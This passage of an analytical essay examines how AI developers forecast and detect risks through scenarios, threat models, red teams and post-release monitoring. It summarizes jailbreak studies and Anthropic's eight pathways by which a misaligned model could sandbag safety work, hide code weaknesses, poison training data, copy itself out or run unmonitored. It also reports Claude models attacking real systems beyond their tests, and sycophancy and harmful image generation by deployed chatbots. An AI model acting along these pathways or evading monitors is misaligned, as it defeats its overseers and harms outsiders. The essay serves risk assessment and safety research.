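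The declarations are weak evidence too, because a developer may declare that a model has reached a threshold when it simply can't rule that out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is how the company defines High. It pointed to a series of small improvements in models that were already close to the threshold. The test results were mixed. The new model did no better than earlier ones on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

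OpenAI correctly forecast its own doubts, predicting that it would soon be unable to call its models safe by this standard. Predicting these doubts is useful because they trigger the safeguards. But OpenAI both made the forecast and judged the outcome. It also had some control over the timing, because it could hold back a model until the safeguards were ready and declare the threshold reached on the day of release. The lead times in the table therefore partly measure how long the companies took to prepare.

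Active Site's trial suggests that the biology warnings may, strictly speaking, have been false alarms. It used models from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI declared High, and found no measurable benefit to novices. The trial isn't conclusive, because it covered only three tasks and because OpenAI's threshold concerns novices with some basic relevant training, who might benefit more from the same advice. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent also thought it could significantly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. Given the harm a biological attack could do, OpenAI was right to act before it had proof. But that doesn't make its forecast correct, and counting July 2025 as a successful forecast would overstate OpenAI's accuracy.

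A developer that writes down its forecasts before each training run could make them better evidence by depositing all of them with an outside evaluator. One forecast might give a 70% chance that the model will solve at least half of a fixed set of hacking problems by June. The evaluator would run the tests and later publish every forecast, including those that proved wrong.

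## Scenarios, threat models and red teams

Forecasters can only assign probabilities to events that someone has thought of. Companies use scenarios, threat models and red teams to come up with those events. Experiments suggest that these practices help people name more things that could go wrong. The evidence that they help people judge the dangers more accurately is much weaker, and a company with a long list still can't tell how much is missing from it.

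### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the early 1970s, described it in two 1985 articles in *Harvard Business Review*. In 1972 his team showed managers futures in which the oil-producing countries limited supply and the price jumped. The team also explained that business could go on as usual only if companies found a great deal of new oil, the producing countries pumped as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident interrupted supply. Wack called these three conditions miracles. He wanted managers to stop believing their own forecast, which earlier scenarios had failed to make them do.

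War and an embargo followed in October 1973, and the oil price roughly quadrupled within months. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team after the crisis, wrote that Shell was the only big oil company that was emotionally prepared, and that it rose from one of the weaker companies to one of the two largest.

Both men had helped build the method they praised. Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist for part of the 1970s, published a paper in 2012 to correct popular accounts of what happened. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson treats the scenarios partly as a way for Shell to shape how other people saw the future of oil. James Akins, the US State Department's oil expert, also saw trouble coming, and in April 1973 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* subtitled "This Time the Wolf Is Here".

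Shell's managers may well have reacted faster because they had rehearsed the shock. But nobody can say how much the rehearsal contributed to the company's later success, because there is no way to observe how Shell would have done without it. Wack's team was also working on a danger that specialists were already discussing, so the episode is better evidence that scenarios can make managers take a known danger seriously than that they reveal an unknown one.

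### Experiments on scenarios and premortems

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but people often find the detailed story more believable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 survey of 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and typically answered 0.47%. This was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

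Tetlock found a related problem when he had political experts work through detailed scenarios (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates the most because they could imagine how almost any scenario might come about.

A safety team can easily make the same mistake. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious incident with its next model at 10%. It then writes six vivid accounts of how the first such incident might happen and gives each a 5% chance. Only one of them can be the first, so the chances add up to 30%, even though the team has learned nothing new about the model. The team could catch the mistake by comparing this sum with its original estimate.

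Other experiments give more support to scenarios. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that management students who went through a full scenario process were less swayed by how a problem was worded and made better decisions. In the experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, experts judged long-range investments before and after reading scenarios. They favored an investment more if it did well in the scenario and less if it did badly, and after several scenarios they tended to prefer more flexible options. Flexibility is useful to an AI developer that doesn't know which danger will come first. But the investments lay too far in the future for the researchers to check whether the experts had chosen well.

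In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), which says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The study he cited, *Back to the future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), doesn't support that claim. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain, but placing the outcome in the past rather than the future made little difference. The experimenters didn't test whether the explanations were correct.

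In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by having 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its strengths and weaknesses, or only its weaknesses. This is useful if the team was overconfident, as Google's employees were about their own projects, but if the plan was good, the premortem made people's judgment worse. Still, a premortem takes perhaps an hour, so it is worth doing if it helps a developer find one real problem before a training run.

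### From a threat model to a test

A threat model has to be specific enough for someone to test one of its steps, whereas a scenario can stay vague about who does what. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, members of this industry body usually start by choosing a broad area of risk, such as cyberattack. They then work with specialists to write threat scenarios, drawing on past cases and on what they expect future models to do. The scenarios determine which tests they build.

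Suppose a criminal group with some money and little skill wants to hold a hospital to ransom. It has to get into one employee's computer, spread to the main servers, lock the records, and prevent the hospital from restoring a backup. The harm comes last, when the hospital cancels operations. At each step the team asks what the group needs, what stops it today, and what an AI model would change.

Suppose the group's chances at the four steps are 90%, 5%, 80% and 70%. Its chance of completing the attack is the product, about 2.5%. A model that made the third step certain would raise this only to about 3%, while a model that raised the second step from 5% to 50% would raise it to about 25%. The second step, spreading to the servers, limits the group most, so the developer should test that first. It could build a copy of a hospital network, recruit people about as skilled as the criminals, give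 half of them the model, and compare how many in each half reach the servers.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment and describes two alternatives. One, which takes fewer resources, compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests, the developer may not need to do more. But a model can score lower overall and still have a new capability, such as operating a computer, in which case the developer should ask specialists which bottlenecks it might remove. The other alternative, which takes more resources, simulates most of the attack from beginning to end, so the developer doesn't have to guess which step is the obstacle.

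The main weakness of the bottleneck method is that the developer has to guess the obstacle and may guess wrong. The criminals might skip the second step by buying an administrator's stolen password, and a model that failed the developer's test would then look safer than it was. Specialists can also overestimate the danger. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial expected far more novices with AI to succeed than did. A developer that had trusted them would have misjudged which step was holding beginners back. End-to-end simulations are therefore worth their cost for the worst harms, even if a developer runs them only once or twice a year to check its cheaper tests.

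### Software that lists harms

Most deployers have no virologists or professional hackers to write threat models. Researchers have built tools to help ordinary product teams think of harms, and have tested two of these tools on people who do this work.

*AHA!: Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that starts from a description of a planned product. It pairs each group of people the product affects with each common way an AI system goes wrong, and writes a short unfinished story for every pair. For a hiring tool, one story might concern an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the stories by describing the harm. The researchers examined 4,113 harms for five products and found that people and the model together produced a more varied collection than either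 did alone.

They also interviewed nine professionals in responsible AI, who came across affected groups and harms they believed they would otherwise have missed. But some worried that although the tool would help them think up harms, it would leave them with too many to read through. The five products had 4,113 harms in total, an average of more than 800 each. At two minutes per harm, a reviewer would need about 27 hours for one product.

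*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows developers potential harms while they are still writing the instructions for an AI application. It displays news reports of related incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants got better at identifying harms on their own after using it. They also thought more about the people an application would affect and about less immediate harms.

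Neither study followed products after release, so nobody knows how many of the listed harms occurred or how many actual harms the lists left out. Both tools draw on what people have already written about AI. They are a good way for a deployer to avoid repeating known mistakes, but they are likely to help a frontier developer less with an ability no earlier model had.

### What different red teams find

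Red teamers can attack a system and see what happens without first agreeing on how it might fail. Still, what they find depends heavily on the kind of attacker the developer chooses.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowd workers to make Anthropic's early models misbehave and collected 38,961 attacks. The harmful outputs they found ranged from offensive jokes to subtler unethical advice. A small share of the workers produced most of the attacks, so the results from a crowd of several hundred people can mostly reflect the ideas of a few dozen. Ordinary crowd workers also can't tell whether a recipe for a dangerous chemical would work.

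Automated attackers are much more productive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write questions for another and drew out tens of thousands of offensive replies. They then trained the attacking model to succeed more often. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. A developer that looked only at the success rate would have overrated this attacker, which had found roughly one flaw many times over. The method also needs a separate program to recognize bad replies, so it can't find harms that program hasn't been taught to recognize.

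Skilled people are better than automated attacks at changing their approach during a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed this with defenses that single-message automated attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. Human red teamers, who could send several messages, succeeded more than 70% of the time. Part of their advantage came from the extra messages, which automated attackers can also use.

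*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 hacking challenges against language models. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only about 5% of the participants used automation, and they were probably more skilled than the rest, so the gap probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. People working by hand were often faster on puzzles that needed a creative idea.

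The number of attackers also matters. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack filters meant to block answers about chemical weapons and similar dangers. In 2024, 183 experienced participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the filters on every forbidden question. Early in 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version, which refused far fewer harmless requests, to attacks from the public. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of experts with the public. But the results show that a developer can conclude little from 3,000 hours without a success, and attackers have far more hours than that after release.

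A developer can also have people attack its oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how a METR staff member looked for holes in the system that monitors Anthropic's own use of its models. This one outsider found several that Anthropic hadn't known about, though reassuringly none were as severe as the ones it already knew about.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play out a crisis in assigned roles. The best evidence for this method comes from outside AI. Kesten Green (2005) gave people descriptions of real but disguised conflicts, such as a hostile takeover, and asked how they would end. Across eight conflicts, students who acted out the parties' roles reached the real outcome 62% of the time. Game theorists who only thought about the conflicts were right about half as often, little better than chance. Role-playing seems to help because each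 side reacts to what the other has just done, and one person thinking alone has trouble imagining those reactions.

An AI company could use this method to predict how a rival would respond to a delayed release, or how its own managers would treat a warning that arrived two days before a launch. Published results from AI exercises offer less evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe patterns that organizers saw in 43 sessions of a game about competition over advanced AI. These patterns are the organizers' impressions, which they didn't score against real events. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other governments in 2024, and used them to write a guide to sharing information. A developer can judge such an exercise by the problems it helps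 the developer find and fix, such as nobody on duty having the authority to stop a training run.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

All these methods produce lists, and at some point a developer has to decide whether its list is good enough. Anthropic has made this decision in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers how a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its makers' intentions, could use its access inside an organization to make a later catastrophe more likely. It names eight pathways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February had the same eight and rated the protection against each:

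| Pathway | How often the model would have to misbehave | Protection from the model's lack of motive | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing many pieces of safety research badly on purpose | Often | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Sometimes | Strong | Moderate |
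| Copying itself to an outside computer and running there | Rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Sometimes | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Misleading decision-makers in major governments | Often | Strong | Weak |

The ratings sensibly depend on how often a model would have to misbehave. If a pathway requires hundreds of acts, Anthropic expects its tests to have revealed the tendency already. If a few acts are enough, the tests could miss the tendency, and the company needs monitoring to detect the misbehavior as it happens. The sixth pathway is the least protected, because one successful launch could have serious consequences and both main protections are limited.

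In February Anthropic declined to argue that its list of eight pathways was sufficient, writing, "We don't believe the space of such risks is deeply understood". It claimed only that these pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and that similar safeguards would stop, covered the vast majority of the risk. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dropped the last two pathways because few outsiders could use the model. It called the other six "sufficiently representative" but repeated the caveat.

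By August Anthropic had titled one of its main claims "Threat modeling is sufficient". It divides the expected harm from misalignment into a part that runs through the eight pathways and a part that doesn't. For the first part, it multiplies the probability of each kind of misalignment by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It has no quantities to multiply for the second part, so it argues that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities they found, and that each is either unlikely or something the company would detect and stop in time.

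This is stronger than it may sound, because the same safeguards apply to many plans. A model following a ninth pathway would probably still have to reason about it, and Anthropic's monitors read much of that reasoning. They look for deception and weakened security in general, as well as steps along the eight pathways.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary but rejects the conclusion. Anthropic's staff listed eight dangers and explained how they had dealt with each. Their success with those eight is weak evidence that they could handle a ninth, because they had the chance to prepare for the eight. Machine-learning researchers avoid the same mistake by testing a model on examples held out of its training data. Success with the eight dangers would be evidence about unlisted ones only if the people who designed the safeguards hadn't had those eight in mind.

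Suppose each of the eight listed pathways carries a 0.1% risk, 0.8% in total, and the unlisted ones together carry 2%. Anthropic could then eliminate every danger on its list and still leave more than two-thirds of the risk. It also couldn't tell from its analysis of the eight whether the unlisted risk was 2% or 0.02%.

Mowshowitz adds that several pathways require a model to plot harm deliberately, whereas much of the harm in OpenAI's failures of the summer, including the Hugging Face breach, was incidental to the model's pursuit of another goal. Anthropic's threat model came to cover less unintended harm. In February it included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By April it excluded honest mistakes, though it still counted harm that was a side effect of misaligned behavior. A company can make its list of pathways more complete by narrowing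 what the list has to cover, and a reader who sees only the later version won't notice the change.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

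A model's limited ability is a better reason for calm than a list of pathways that seems complete, because a model that can't carry out a long, secret plan can't carry out an unlisted one either. But that reason stops applying as models improve. The August report names four limitations of its case, including that models might be better at hiding things than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale, but it doesn't name the possibility that a pathway is missing.

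### How to measure what a list leaves out

People are bad at noticing gaps in a list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) demonstrated this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major branches removed, and should have assigned about 47% to that category, but assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. An AI developer's staff also work from an incomplete list of risks, and nobody has a complete one to compare it with.

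An earlier list of risks can be checked against later incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a test environment built by an outside partner was connected to the internet by mistake. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

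None of the eight pathways describes a model that attacks outsiders while trying to finish a test, so read literally, the list anticipated none of the five incidents. That standard is too harsh, because the pathways are routes to catastrophe and these incidents fell far short of one. It is also fair to ask whether Anthropic foresaw the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two tendencies of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards but didn't anticipate where they would do damage.

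The incidents are stronger evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice. One of the four took place in January 2026, before the February report came out, but the company found it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. The behavior in the British exercise was not rare. At a rate of nine in 43, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing it. Finding it earlier would have required a test that imitated the internet convincingly enough for the model to misbehave without hurting anyone.

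A developer that wants to score its lists this way should set the scoring rules beforehand, or it can always find a pathway that roughly fits. Anthropic took a first step in February with a table of findings that would cast doubt on its assessment. One was an audited model attempting an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action. But the action counted only if it could substantially raise the risk from one of the listed pathways, so a new danger might not have qualified. An outside judge could instead classify each incident by whether the list had named its cause, route and victim.

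Developers can also estimate how many pathways they have missed before anything goes wrong. Suppose two teams list pathways independently. The first finds eight, the second finds ten, and four appear on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found half of all the pathways, there are about 20. The teams have 14 between them, so about six are missing. Software engineers have used this calculation since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program. AI safety researchers read the same papers, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true number missing is probably higher than this estimate.

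A company can make a similar estimate from its near misses. If it has sorted 50 of them into types, and six of the types have occurred only once, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is about six in 50, or 12%. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed this method while breaking codes in the Second World War. It assumes that the next near miss comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so a company should start a new count when it introduces a much more capable model.

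Given Mowshowitz's objection, the most direct test would be for an outside group to write 20 new pathways and keep them secret from the people who design the safeguards. Red teamers would then instruct a model to attempt each one in a sealed copy of the company's systems. If the safeguards stopped 18, the company could estimate that they would stop about 90% of unlisted dangers of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. Once its staff had seen the pathways and fixed the two failures, the next test would need 20 new pathways.

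## Watching for misuse and harm after release

After releasing a model, a developer can watch how people use it and discover harms that no threat model listed. But others had identified the danger months or years before people were harmed by OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and by xAI's chatbot Grok in early 2026. The companies either weren't looking for it or went ahead anyway.

### Weak signals and early notice

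The idea of weak signals comes from the management theorist Igor Ansoff. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he noted that the 1973 oil crisis surprised large companies even though some of their managers had forecasts of it on their desks. Early information is usually too vague to justify a full plan, so Ansoff advised companies to match their response to what they know. If managers only sense a threat, they can watch it more closely. Once they know where it is coming from, they can make the company more flexible. They should commit serious money only when they know what form it will take. An AI developer that gets a few strange emails from users could have someone read 200 similar conversations that week, long before it knows enough to retrain the model.

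Ansoff later wrote that a signal has to pass three filters. The company has to collect it, managers have to think it matters, and the people in power have to let it affect what the company does.

George Day and Paul Schoemaker's *Scanning the Periphery* (2005) compares a company's attention to eyesight, sharp for its main customers and rivals but dim at the edges. To improve this "peripheral vision", they suggest that managers ask what the company has missed before and what its mavericks are trying to tell it. They cite a survey of 140 corporate strategists, two-thirds of whom said that important moves by competitors had surprised their companies in the previous five years. The survey doesn't show that scanning would have helped.

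Some of the best evidence on early warning comes from public health. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, used Google searches to estimate flu activity one to two weeks before official American figures came out. Their system gave earlier notice of ordinary flu seasons, which people already knew how to recognize, but it missed an unusual event, the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the system later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and that a simple projection from the official figures did better.

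### What developers and deployers can see

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The company relies on monitoring most for influence operations and other harmful manipulation, because it thinks pre-release tests are less suited to those risks.

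Usage logs cover everything that passes through a developer's servers, which is far too much for people to read, so a program has to choose what staff see. Suppose seven users in 10,000 show signs of a mental health crisis, and the program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only 6% of the flags would be right. Staff would need a second check to make the flags useful, and someone would first have to decide to look for such crises.

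Complaints can reveal problems the developer didn't think to look for. But they come from people who know that something is wrong and dislike it, and a user who enjoys constant flattery is unlikely to complain. Threat-intelligence investigators start from a suspicious account and work out who is behind it and what they want. The developer learns much more about each case this way, but it takes longer.

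Incident databases let companies learn from one another's failures, though often not very early. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news reports. One of its records, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), is dated February 15, about six weeks after Grok's sexualized images had become international news.

A deployer can see what happens after the model gives its answer. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the program's alerts with patients' outcomes at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of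 all patients. Epic needed hospitals' records to learn this, and it overhauled the program the following year.

A developer can notice when one attacker spreads work across several deployers' products, even if each deployer sees only a part that looks harmless. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer cannot see how those copies are used.

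### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI didn't expect

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It built its first rules and detection systems around the abuses it expected, such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malware. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies as examples. The company said it had either not anticipated such misuse or not expected it to be so common.

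OpenAI had anticipated spam but underestimated how common it would be. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, which Educative's *Navigating Risks* quotes, listed spam alongside misinformation, phishing and fraudulent essays. The racist role-play is more likely to be a harm that nobody at the company had imagined, or at least that nobody had thought worth preparing for.

OpenAI also guessed wrong about what propaganda would look like. People running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. The pilot took few resources and corrected a mistaken threat model, which supports learning from use.

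OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether influence operations were rarer than spam. They may only have been harder to catch, since propagandists do more than spammers selling fake pills to look like ordinary users.

### GPT-4o, attachment and flattery

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) reported that some early testers had talked to the model as though they were forming a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these exchanges appeared benign and that it intended to study emotional reliance further.

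The worry was at least four years old by then. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a 2020 debate inside OpenAI about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to give people chatbot companions. Replika's staff could see that many users were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found some of its answers disturbing. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

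OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, because lonely or unwell people may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI's system card had suggested that a humanlike voice might increase the risk, but voice made no difference in the study.

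In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

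OpenAI created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health for a version of GPT-5 that it launched in October 2025, according to an addendum to that model's system card. It had raised the issue almost 14 months earlier in the GPT-4o card, but set it aside as a topic for research while the product grew. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure shows how many vulnerable people a company can overlook if it doesn't look for them, though it doesn't measure the harm ChatGPT did, because many of them would have had symptoms without it.

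A related failure happened much faster. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more likely to flatter users and agree with them, a tendency called sycophancy. Users quickly complained. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's release process. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

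The trial measured whether people liked the model. People tend to like flattery even though it is a flaw, so including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

This is another case of a developer setting aside a harm that its testers had noticed, although the decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy about four updates in five, their unease about this one was weak evidence of harm. A company could measure how reliable its testers' concerns are by recording their verdicts before each release and checking them a month later.

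The quick reversal also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a version from March, one of those its chief executive had described as too sycophantic. That version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

### Grok and a harm that outsiders predicted

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, released an image and video generator called Grok Imagine in August 2025. It had a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity, though not from real photos that users uploaded. Ten days later, 15 consumer and child-safety groups wrote to American law enforcement officials. In Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), they pointed out that xAI could lift this restriction at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

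In December, xAI added image editing to X, the social network it owns. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini. That was 139 days after the letter, about as long as OpenAI had to prepare after its first warning about biology.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and found 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000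 to 28,000.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams had also repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and X's staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. One worker had often seen requests to undress someone since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images, and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal.

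Outsiders and staff had already described the harm, the tool and even the missing safeguard, so no further scanning was needed. In Ansoff's terms, the signal reached the people in power, but they did not act on it. They had a commercial reason to ignore it, since downloads of Grok's app rose 72% in early January.

### What developers' misuse reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. These give a rough check on which predicted abuses have appeared.

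Influence operations and fraud did appear. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, most of which were using AI to speed up methods they already had. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

The predictions about hacking came true more dramatically. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, with a few successes, and that the model had done 80–90% of the work. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, which limited the damage. Anthropic detected this campaign in September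 2025, five months before OpenAI deployed the first model it rated High in cybersecurity, so attackers had found a serious use for models still below that level.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes an abuse that security researchers had predicted for years, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Any single exchange could have looked like ordinary use, so Anthropic had to compare accounts to find the pattern.

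None of these reports describes a biological attack, the danger developers have prepared for most. That is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because such attacks would be rare in any case, a careful attacker would avoid a monitored service, and a company might not publish the details of an attempt. The reports also leave out everything the investigators missed. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead using other tools only because the user later returned with reports suggesting it had.

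### Whether deployers' checks change products

A deployer can write an impact assessment before it launches a product, try the product on a few users, and collect reports of harm afterward. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess each year how their services could cause harm, and outside auditors review their safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand.

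X has published three of these reports. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of them assessed Grok, even though it was built into the platform. The scope X set for its assessment left out the product that later caused the trouble. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

A company can also identify a risk and still fail to reduce it. The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements in its first four annual assessments, but that the risk remained largely unchanged and Meta failed to learn from experience. A month earlier, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how its video recommendations might lead users into harmful sequences (Isola, 2026,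 *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Both companies can still contest these findings. Because regulators investigate the platforms they suspect, these cases can't show how often an assessment leads a company to quietly fix a problem. OpenAI may soon provide another test, because the Commission has now put ChatGPT under the same extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

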